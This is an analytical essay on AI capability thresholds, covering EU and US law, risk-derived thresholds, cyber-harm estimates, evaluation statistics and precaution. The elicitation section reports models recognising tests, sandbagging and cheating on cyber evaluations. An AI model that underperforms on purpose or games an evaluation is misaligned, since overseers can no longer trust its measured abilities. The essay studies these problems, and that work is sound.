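Executives make the final decisions. At Meta, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign each model its level. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety group's advice, although a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment and safeguards are adequate.

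### What the law requires

No law in the European Union, California or New York specifies a capability level at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The laws cover developers based on how much computation they use, describe the harm they are meant to prevent, and let companies set the capability thresholds.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. It defines these as capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the leading models improve. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Act describes systemic risk in terms of large effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, but sets no threshold in deaths or money. The Commission has been able to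 fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to define measurable risk tiers, based on capabilities, for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Each company chooses where to set its tiers, but at least one must be higher than its model has reached. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused.

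California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European figure. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, who must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

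SB 53 also requires developers to follow the framework they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a company can break the law by ignoring a threshold it wrote itself. That makes its promises more credible, but gives it a reason to promise less, or to use words like "substantially" that make a threshold hard to violate. Under Europe's ash rules, an airline also writes its own safety case, but a regulator can refuse it. California has no equivalent power to reject a threshold for being too high.

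New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and made the law similar to California's, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

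The legal definitions of catastrophe are much broader than some of the companies' own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under California law but fall well short of OpenAI's definition. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for even larger dangers, such as threats to human existence, and covers the legal definitions in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) also published a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Its contents list has risk tiers for the same four dangers as the European code, including manipulation, for which the *Preparedness Framework* has no threshold. These less famous documents are probably the best place to start when working out which promises a court could enforce.

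Congress has not yet passed a law of this kind. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals under discussion in early December, all of which would let the federal government block dangerous models. Anthropic has drafted its own proposal, which Politico obtained in October. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. These figures are California's, but the proposal would use them to decide whether a model may be released. Someone would still have to work out which abilities make harm on that scale likely enough to justify blocking a model.

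## Can a capability threshold be derived from an acceptable level of harm?

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues proposed deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, the most risk it will accept. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces the paths from an AI model's abilities to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that threshold. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company then bases its decisions mainly on tests of the ability.

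Deriving capability thresholds from an acceptable level of harm lets a company measure every danger in the same unit, such as expected deaths or dollars. A company that sets its thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks separately may unknowingly accept far more expected harm from one than from the other. Fixing the acceptable level in advance also makes it harder to decide, once a profitable model is ready, that its risk is tolerable. But Koessler and colleagues thought AI risk estimates were too unreliable to determine thresholds, and wanted companies to weigh them alongside expert judgement.

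The acceptable level is hard to choose, and most regulators seem to have copied it from other industries or countries. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances is a yearly chance of one in 10,000. A Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is one in a billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. The right level also depends on how many scenarios it covers. American rocket launches once had three limits of 30 in a million, one each for debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

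### The nuclear model

Koessler and colleagues took the idea of using risk thresholds indirectly from American nuclear regulation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals, finalized in 1986, contain two numerical objectives. The first is that the risk of a reactor accident promptly killing an average person living near the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of that person's risk of dying in all other accidents. For example, if people have a one in 2,000 chance of dying in other accidents each year, the plant may add a risk of at most one in two million. The second is that the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

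An engineer can't check a pump against a risk limit of one in two million, so the agency also uses measures tied more directly to the plant's equipment. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, say that damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large release of radioactivity less than once in a million. They describe these limits as requirements on operators, but the NRC says that its safety goals policy "was not a regulation". In 1990 the Commission told its staff to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough" (NRC 1998). The goals mainly influenced how the agency analysed whether existing plants needed improvements.

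A hundred reactors that only just met the first limit would damage one core a century on average, which is too rare to measure by waiting. Engineers instead break an accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to count, such as a valve sticking, and combine them in a model of the plant. In an invented example, a plant loses outside power once in ten years, and each of its two backup generators fails to start one time in 50. If the generators fail independently, the plant loses all power once in 25,000 years. If one flood can disable both, the plant loses all power much more often, just as having four engines gave little protection to an airliner flying through ash.

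This approach differed from the NRC's usual one, which NRC (1995) describes as considering a set of challenges to safety and determining how to deal with each. Most AI companies' frameworks still work that way. To go further, the companies would need something like the nuclear industry's failure records. Among AI dangers, cybercrime comes closest to having such records.

### Putting a price on cyberattacks

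In July 2026 Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to work out minimum thresholds that all the leading companies could share. For each type of cyberattack, they calculate the expected harm per year as

E[*H*] = *N* × *P* × *h*

where *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* is the harm from each success. They compare the harm with AI and without it, and add up the differences across all types of attack. They then multiply the result by an exposure multiplier for the way the company releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the company's own servers. It is 2 if anyone can download the model's weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

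The starting point is the harm that cybercrime does without AI, which is taken to be $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The figure comes from an estimate published in early 2026 that combined surveys of victims with spending on cybersecurity. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, but many victims never report.

Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack. One type, ransomware and similar break-ins at large companies, accounts for $100 billion, based on 50,000 attempts a year, a 50 percent success rate and $4 million of harm per success. They assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic introduced in April 2026, would lead to 10 percent more attempts, and that 60 percent of the extra attempts would succeed. That would add 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million,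 or $12 billion. Across all ten types, public access to the model would add $67.9 billion a year.

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year, central estimate | If cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 to $271.6 billion |
| Anyone, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion | $13.6 to $135.8 billion |
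| Anyone, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 to $0.63 billion |
| The company's own staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access allows, given a baseline of about $67 billion. Over the full range for the baseline, the required level is about 0.7 to 7 percent.

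Limiting access to vetted users meets this target in the table, but only because Anterola and colleagues assume that vetting removes 99.9 percent of the exposure to the least skilled attackers and about 99 percent of the exposure to ransomware gangs. If a little over three times as much exposure got through, the added harm would pass $1 billion. They present the 1.5 percent as a target for auditors to check and don't claim that any existing safeguards achieve it.

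### How much of the calculation is guesswork

Only the $500 billion total has much outside support among the numbers behind the $67.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the exposure multipliers and nearly all the other inputs themselves, and that they made the ten types of attack add up to $500 billion. The 60 percent success rate is the share of test runs in which Mythos Preview completed an attack on a simulated company network. Anterola and colleagues get a success rate of 8.4 percent, about a seventh as high, when they instead multiply estimates for each step of such an attack.

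The calculation also leaves out effects that would raise or lower the estimate. It counts only the extra attempts and assumes that criminals who were already active would gain nothing from the model. If their ransomware attacks on large companies also began to succeed 60 percent of the time, the added harm from those attacks would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The calculation also leaves out AI that helps defenders. Even if defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from phishing, fraud and other attacks by less skilled criminals, about $18 billion would remain.

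An earlier paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), shows how to check such figures against real crime. It considers ten ransomware groups that each make 200 attacks a year. If 6.4 percent of attacks succeed and each success causes $800,000 of harm, the total harm is $102 million a year. At an average ransom of $165,000, each group would collect about $2.1 million, leaving roughly $150,000 for each of its ten members after costs, which is a believable income for a criminal. Together, the groups would collect about $21 million, a small share of the $813 million that victims worldwide paid in 2024.

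Anterola and colleagues' figures do worse on this check. They estimate that two types of ransomware attack do $155 billion of harm a year without AI, about 190 times the ransoms paid in 2024. Lost business and repairs cost more than the ransom, but in the earlier paper the total harm was only about five times the ransom. Some payments go unrecorded, and one of the two types includes other break-ins, but these two factors are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Ransomware probably accounts for much less of the $500 billion than Anterola and colleagues assume.

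A more basic problem is that the total hardly depends on the ability the threshold is meant to limit. By the paper's own figures, a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm, nearly all of it through phishing, fraud and simple malware. Much weaker models would therefore also have exceeded a $1 billion limit, so the calculation can't show what level of ability makes the danger unacceptable.

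Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on test results instead. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once tests showed that its model could complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time. Anterola and colleagues say this threshold would stand even if the dollar figures changed, so they have not derived a capability threshold from an acceptable level of harm, even for the danger with the best data. Their calculation is more useful for comparing ways of releasing a model, because the gap between public and vetted access is so large.

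The $1 billion limit is also a poor match for its source, California's SB 53, which counts damage from a single incident. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small thefts, so criminals could do that much harm without any one attack coming near the law's definition of a catastrophe. Conversely, a model that created a 1 percent yearly chance of a $50 billion attack would add only $500 million of expected harm a year and stay under the $1 billion limit, even though the attack would be 50 times California's limit.

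A limit set at 0.1 percent of existing harm, like the nuclear one, would remove the uncertainty about the size of the baseline. With a $500 billion baseline, it would allow $500 million a year, and exposure would have to fall to about 0.7 percent of public access. In this model, that percentage is the same whether the true baseline is $100 billion or $1 trillion, because the limit and the added harm are both proportional to the baseline. But Koessler and colleagues prefer absolute limits, because a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

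### No number for biology, and a speed limit for research

For biological weapons, none of the three terms in the formula can be estimated from past attacks. There have been practically no sophisticated ones in modern times, so there is no record of how many people try, how often they succeed or how many people they kill. Anterola and colleagues don't give even illustrative values for the number of attempts or the deaths.

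They focus on the chance of success, which they split into six stages from planning to avoiding detection. AI chatbots help most with information, while several later stages depend on materials and practical skill. If an attacker has a one in 1,000 chance of getting through those later stages, even perfect advice on planning can't raise the overall chance of success above that.

This is reassuring only if the later stages are that hard. An attacker may have several ways through a stage. If three independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of working, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one works. Laboratory automation and AI design tools are also making some of the practical work easier. The answer therefore depends heavily on estimates for the stages that experts know least about.

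Anterola and colleagues found no published set of expert estimates that covers every stage, uses a clear baseline and has support across companies, so they can describe only what a future threshold might look like. It could apply when a model more than doubles an attacker's chance of success in at least a tenth of simulations, with the improvement concentrated in the hardest stages.

Automated AI research could make every other danger arrive sooner, so it has no single path to harm. There is also no precedent from which to estimate the damage. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose a common threshold based on the rate of progress, set at five times the usual rate for at least three months.

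They chose this figure to fit the companies' existing thresholds. OpenAI's fivefold rate is much faster than Anthropic's doubled rate, but it can add the same amount of progress over a shorter period. Three months at five times the usual rate produce 15 months of normal progress, and a year at double the usual rate produces 24 months, so each adds 12 months.

The threshold was tested on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in the 357 days between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and another 16 in the 134 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. Progress was about 2.7 times as fast in the second period, which was still below the threshold.

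This threshold is meant to be one every company has in effect already accepted, so it would not make any of them stricter. It also counts only progress that has already happened, whereas Anthropic's own threshold allows for progress the company expects.

### Updating the odds with Bayesian networks

Anterola and colleagues use single values for most of their inputs. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, prefer a Bayesian network. This is a diagram of linked variables, each with a probability for each of its possible states. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others.

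Suppose analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a model writes phishing emails as well as an expert. They estimate that losses from phishing have a 40 percent chance of doubling if it does, and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of doubling is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 19 percent. Next they run a trial that an expert-level model would pass 80 percent of the time and a weaker one 10 percent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is expert-level rises to 77 percent, and the chance that losses will double rises to 33 percent. A company could set a risk threshold at, say, 25 percent, which the estimate would cross only after the model passed the trial.

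Jackson and colleagues outline the variables that a real network for phishing would need, including how convincing the messages are, how well attackers choose their targets, how much of the work they automate and how many attacks they make. There is some evidence on each. In one experiment, 54 percent of recipients clicked on links in automated, personalised messages, compared with 12 percent for ordinary phishing. Recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled from the second quarter of 2020 to the second quarter of 2025, although AI is only one possible reason.

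This method can combine tests, crime statistics and expert opinion, and give less weight to opinions that experts hold with less confidence. Engineers already use such networks for rare accidents such as ship collisions. But Jackson and colleagues don't calculate a threshold for phishing, and they admit that data on AI-enabled attacks are sparse and that no data exist to validate a network for intolerable risks. Some of the available statistics come from security companies, which may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Even a perfect network wouldn't determine how much risk is intolerable, which they call a societal question.

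### Are invented numbers better than none?

The main objection to all these methods is that they can make guesses look like measurements. Someone who reads that exposure must fall to 1.5 percent may treat 1.4 percent as safe, although the inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of five. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores". Jackson and colleagues argue that probability distributions prevent false precision. Distributions do show uncertainty, but experts can misjudge a range as badly as a single number.

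A company also has a reason to choose inputs that keep its own model below the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate each step of an attack, so that no one person can easily bias the overall estimate, and having regulators check the results.

They answer the broader objection by arguing that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model. A capability threshold without any estimate of harm still depends on assumptions about how many people would misuse the model and how much damage they would do. Leaving those assumptions out of the document makes them harder to criticise without making them more accurate. By contrast, anyone can compare Anterola and colleagues' ransomware figures with the ransoms that victims paid.

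Experts seem to agree both that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing models and that a lack of reliable estimates makes such thresholds hard to set and apply. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, a study by researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), the average was 1.22 for the first statement and 1.23 for the second.

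Support for basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds was weaker, at 0.54. Respondents from private companies were neutral on average (−0.08), while the others mildly agreed (0.70). Respondents agreed more strongly, at 1.44, that companies might play down risks to stay below a limit. The survey did not include a question on whether thresholds were a good idea. Schuett is also one of the three researchers behind the 2024 proposal.

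The reply is a good argument for publishing estimates but a weaker one for letting them determine a threshold. Nuclear engineers can count failed pumps and correct their model when it is wrong. Cybercrime researchers can partly check their estimates against ransom payments and insurance claims, so those estimates deserve some influence, especially over who gets access to a model. For biological weapons there is almost nothing to count, so a precise limit on expected deaths would mostly reflect the opinions of whichever experts the company had asked.

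## How surely can anyone tell that a model has crossed a threshold?

The 60 percent success rate that Anterola and colleagues used for Claude Mythos Preview comes from only ten runs. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts.

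Six successes in ten are compatible with any true success rate from about 26 to 88 percent. This range is the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 percent of experiments. Replacing 60 percent with the low or high end of the range changes the added ransomware damage from $12 billion to $5 billion or $18 billion, respectively.

More runs would narrow the range, but they would not show how well the model could do with more computing power, how much it would help criminals attack a defended company, or what its successor will be able to do.

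### What ten runs can show

A model can fail a task ten times in a row and still be capable of it. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of ten failures is (1 − *p*)^10, which is still about 2.5 percent when *p* is 31 percent. The 95 percent interval for zero successes in ten attempts therefore runs from zero to 31 percent.

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts and an earlier version did so in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the two versions were equally good, chance could produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts in April, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported, and in three of ten in the May results, a difference too small to show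 a change in ability on its own.

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold that a model crosses if it completes the whole attack at least some of the time. As a statistical rule, this means that the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate is above zero. A single success always satisfies the rule, no matter how many times the model fails, because a model with a true success rate of zero could never succeed. The interval therefore adds nothing to the fact that the model has succeeded once, and it doesn't protect against a lucky run.

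Like the no-observed-harm level for chemicals, the rule also rewards a company for testing less. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 10 percent chance of crossing the threshold in ten runs and a 63 percent chance in 100. A company could also choose a formula for the interval that keeps its model below the threshold. The rough formula in introductory textbooks puts the lower limit for two successes in ten, GPT-5.5's April result, at minus 5 percent, so the model would not have crossed. That formula is unreliable for such small samples, so a rule based on intervals has to specify a better one.

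One success may be reason enough to act, though, because an attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't need a reliable model. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, 20 independent attempts give a 64 percent chance of at least one success.

Under a rule based on the upper limit, the company instead treats the model as having crossed the threshold unless tests show that its success rate is below some level, such as 5 percent. Ten failures in a row are far too few to show this, since it takes 72 to bring the upper limit below 5 percent. A model can still pass after one lucky success, because one success in 110 runs also puts the upper limit below 5 percent.

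| Successes | 95 percent interval for the true rate | Crossed if the lower limit must be above zero? | Crossed if the lower limit must be above 10 percent? | Crossed unless the upper limit is below 5 percent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0 to 31 percent | No | No | Yes |
| 2 of 10 (GPT-5.5, April) | 3 to 56 percent | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3 of 10 (GPT-5.5, May) | 7 to 65 percent | Yes | No | Yes |
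| 6 of 10 (Mythos Preview, May) | 26 to 88 percent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0 of 72 (invented) | 0 to just under 5 percent | No | No | No |
| 1 of 110 (invented) | 0.02 to just under 5 percent | Yes | No | No |

Companies already use an informal version of the upper-limit rule. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that preliminary test results for its forthcoming Astra model were strong enough that "we cannot rule out Critical capability level at this time". The choice of rule determines whether uncertainty counts for or against a model, but an upper limit gives a company a reason to test more, since its model can be cleared if it keeps failing the capability tests.

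Of all the reasons to doubt a test result, too few runs is probably the cheapest to fix, because those extra runs need not cost much. When GPT-6 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest network later in the year, its median cost was $429. Seventy-two runs at that price would total about $31,000, although failed runs may be more expensive because they can use up the whole budget. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* also lists a free tool that adds runs where a result is uncertain and stops where it is precise enough.

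### How hard the testers tried

A confidence interval covers only chance differences between runs under the same conditions. If those conditions hold the model back, every run underestimates its ability, just as a set of ash forecasts can all start from the same wrong estimate of the eruption. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability in a test, and weak elicitation makes the model look safer than it is.

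Computing power is the easiest part of elicitation to measure. For its collection of short cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute allows 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). It chose a low cap so that it could compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates their abilities. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the cap, and also solved the sixth on every attempt when the cap was removed.

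On the simulated networks, the institute allows up to 100 million tokens and thinks results would probably still improve beyond that. Recent models gain most from a larger token budget, so a fixed cap most understates the ability of the models closest to a threshold. It also distorts the apparent rate of progress. A threshold that specifies an ability without a token budget is therefore incomplete, like the original ash limit, which gave a concentration without a duration.

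Test results also depend on the software around a model. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI programming during 2025 came from products such as Claude Code and Codex, which let a model work through a task using a computer's tools. METR's tests left those products out. Refusals can also distort results, because a model that declines a dangerous request can get the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) advises testers to distinguish refusal from inability, and the AI Security Institute turns off a model's cyber safeguards before measuring its abilities.

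Correcting for a model that recognises the test is much harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and warn that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute described an experiment with an AI agent in an isolated test environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

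A model that recognises a test may still do its best, but it might instead perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. If it did so consistently, 72 failures would be no better evidence than ten, and the upper limit of 5 percent would be invalid. More runs can't replace a method of detecting sandbagging, and the institute has compared ten such methods.

Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026 the institute reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. A model that exploits a loophole in a test may get credit for an ability it lacks, so if a single success can trigger a rule, someone has to check how the model achieved it.

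Most of these errors still make a model seem less capable than it is. A genuine success shows that the model can do the task, but a model that fails might have succeeded with a different budget, software or instructions.

### From a test to harm in the world

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the 32-step network was weakly defended, while Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no route that its designers deliberately left open. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

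Twelve successes in 12 attempts put the true rate above about 74 percent, so luck is no longer a serious explanation. The remaining doubts are about the test conditions. The institute had turned off the cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can do with the released model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

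Testing without safeguards is the right choice for a capability threshold, which concerns what the model can do before anyone restricts it. The missing security team matters more, because real defenders can notice an intruder and shut down access, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours. The test is strong evidence that the model can break into a well-built network that nobody is guarding, but much weaker evidence that it can break into a company with security staff on duty.

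The test also has no comparison group, so it can't measure uplift.

The standard way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. For biological threats, the Frontier Model Forum describes a design in which novices attempt a safe simulation of the important steps, some with a model and some without, and researchers compare how often each group succeeds. This tests the ability to cause real harm more directly than a quiz does, but it needs many participants.

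Suppose 80 novices attempt a task, 40 with a model's help and 40 without. Eight succeed with the model and four without it. The success rate is twice as high with the model, but the 95 percent interval for that ratio runs from about 0.65 to 6. The model could have made people about a third less likely to succeed, or six times as likely. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true rise from 10 to 20 percent, researchers would need about 200 people per group. To detect a rise from 1 to 2 percent, they would need about 2,300 per group.

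So a trial can easily find no significant uplift and still fail to rule out a dangerous amount. Researchers can get more information from each participant by scoring separate stages, but they must then judge how much a gain at one stage matters to the whole task. A cheaper alternative is to test only for "bottlenecks", the skills that experts believe stop most novices. If the model can't supply one of those skills, the threat is probably still limited, provided the experts have picked the right bottleneck and there is no way around it.

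Bengio and colleagues report that the developers that added safeguards as a precaution in 2025 had been unable to rule out that their models could meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. Better trials could narrow the range of possible uplift, but companies may have to get used to some uncertainty because trials of a practical size are unlikely to eliminate it.

Trials become harder as people come to rely on AI. METR (2026) reported that some programmers in its controlled studies held back work because they expected AI to speed it up. A trial that loses those tasks will underestimate AI's benefit. Many programmers also run several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer measures how much they get done. Biology trials don't have this second problem yet, but it will become difficult to find a comparison group that has had no practice with AI.

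### When every model passes

A test is saturated once every new model passes it. Epoch AI, a research organisation, explains that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100 percent on such a test, so their scores don't show which is better. A saturated test can still show that a model has passed a low threshold, but not how far above that threshold the model is or whether it has reached a higher one.

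The AI Security Institute had nearly reached this point by May. The longest task in its collection would take a human expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, even with the low token cap. The Decoder reports that every leading model had been fully solving the institute's basic cyber tasks since at least February. Zero Energy was meant to be hard enough to leave models some room to improve. It took five months to design, build and secure, but models beat it the first time the institute tested them on it.

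When success rates reach their maximum, other measurements can still distinguish models. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to solve Zero Energy, nearly three times as long as the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost $429 compared with $168. Cost also bears more directly on harm, because it limits how many attacks a criminal can afford.

Testers can also use harder tasks. The security company Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that success on its hard challenges rose from 17 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 percent with GPT-6 Astra, while neither model solved any of its "elite" challenges. But a task's difficulty for people doesn't always match its difficulty for models. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on the easy challenges, at 14 percent, than on the hard ones.

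METR has tried to avoid a fixed ceiling by measuring a model's "time horizon", the length of task, judged by how long people take, that the model completes half the time. The estimate becomes less certain as the horizon approaches the length of the longest tasks. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise the estimate considerably.

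Time horizons are also an uneven measure of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A threshold set at ten times the current horizon would require very different amounts of progress depending on where a model started.

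The trend in time horizons is more certain than their level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), another reanalysis, allowed for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This favours thresholds based on a rate of progress, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's for automated research, over thresholds based on a particular task length.

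Research ability is nevertheless becoming harder to measure, according to METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says METR added much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. A computer can't mark that kind of work, so researchers must spend time on every attempt. If models improve, the markers may also find it harder to tell a good research idea from one that only looks good.

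Telling whether a model has crossed a threshold is difficult even with access to a company's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain. METR estimated that progress might be about twice as fast as before, which is almost exactly Anthropic's threshold, so even a small error could change whether the threshold appears to have been crossed. Readers can't judge the error because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

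### The next model

A test result also goes out of date. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, task length grows about 2.4-fold in six months, so a company that tests twice a year would need at least that much margin to avoid crossing a threshold between tests. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months, which would have required only a 1.7-fold margin. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

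A model may gain new abilities while keeping the same name. The improved results for Mythos Preview came from a later version of the same model, and the institute warns that such versions can meaningfully change its estimates. A company that tests only before a public launch could miss this kind of improvement.

Progress can also seem sudden. On Zero Energy, OpenAI's models went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success in every completed run with GPT-6 Astra, with no model in between whose results could have served as a warning. This may be partly because gains at each step multiply, as they do in building a weapon. If an attack has 32 independent steps and no way to recover from a mistake, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes it less than once in 1,000 attempts. At 90 percent per step, the model succeeds 3 percent of the time, and at 98 percent per step,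 52 percent of the time.

Counting the steps a model completes reveals improvement earlier. In the same example, the average rises from four steps to nine as reliability improves from 80 to 90 percent, and then to 23 at 98 percent. The institute records this average for its 32-step network. A company that counted only complete attacks would probably miss the improvement from 80 to 90 percent, because a model that succeeds 3 percent of the time fails ten times in a row about 70 percent of the time.

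## How should precaution be weighed against the cost of restriction?

A company that can't tell whether its model has crossed a threshold still has to decide whether to release it. The simplest rule is to restrict an activity when the probability of harm (*p*) multiplied by its size (*H*) exceeds the cost of restricting it (*C*):

*pH* > *C*

A hypothetical company could delay releasing a model for a year while it builds safeguards that remove the danger, at a cost of $200 million to itself and its users. Without the safeguards, criminals might use the model to cause a disaster costing $100 billion. The cost of the delay equals the expected loss from the disaster when the probability of disaster is 0.2 percent, or one in 500.

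Suppose the company's best estimate of the probability is one in 1,000. The expected harm is then $100 million, half the cost of waiting, so the company should release the model. But if analysts know the probability only to within a factor of 100, it could be anywhere from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The expected harm could then be anywhere from $10 million, a twentieth of the cost of waiting, to $1 billion, five times the cost.

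Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the decision, because the result depends almost entirely on how much weight the company gives the highest estimate, which usually has the least evidence behind it. If the low, middle and high figures are equally likely, the average probability is 0.37 percent and the company should wait. If the high figure has only a 10 percent chance of being right and the other two split the rest equally, the average falls to about 0.15 percent and the company should release.

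### The precautionary principle

Supporters of the precautionary principle want a way to decide without a reliable probability. The principle has many versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted in 1992, holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists wrote in Wisconsin in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity. The argument for this stronger version runs roughly as follows:

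1. The activity could cause serious or irreversible harm.
2. There is credible evidence of the danger, but not enough to establish how likely it is.
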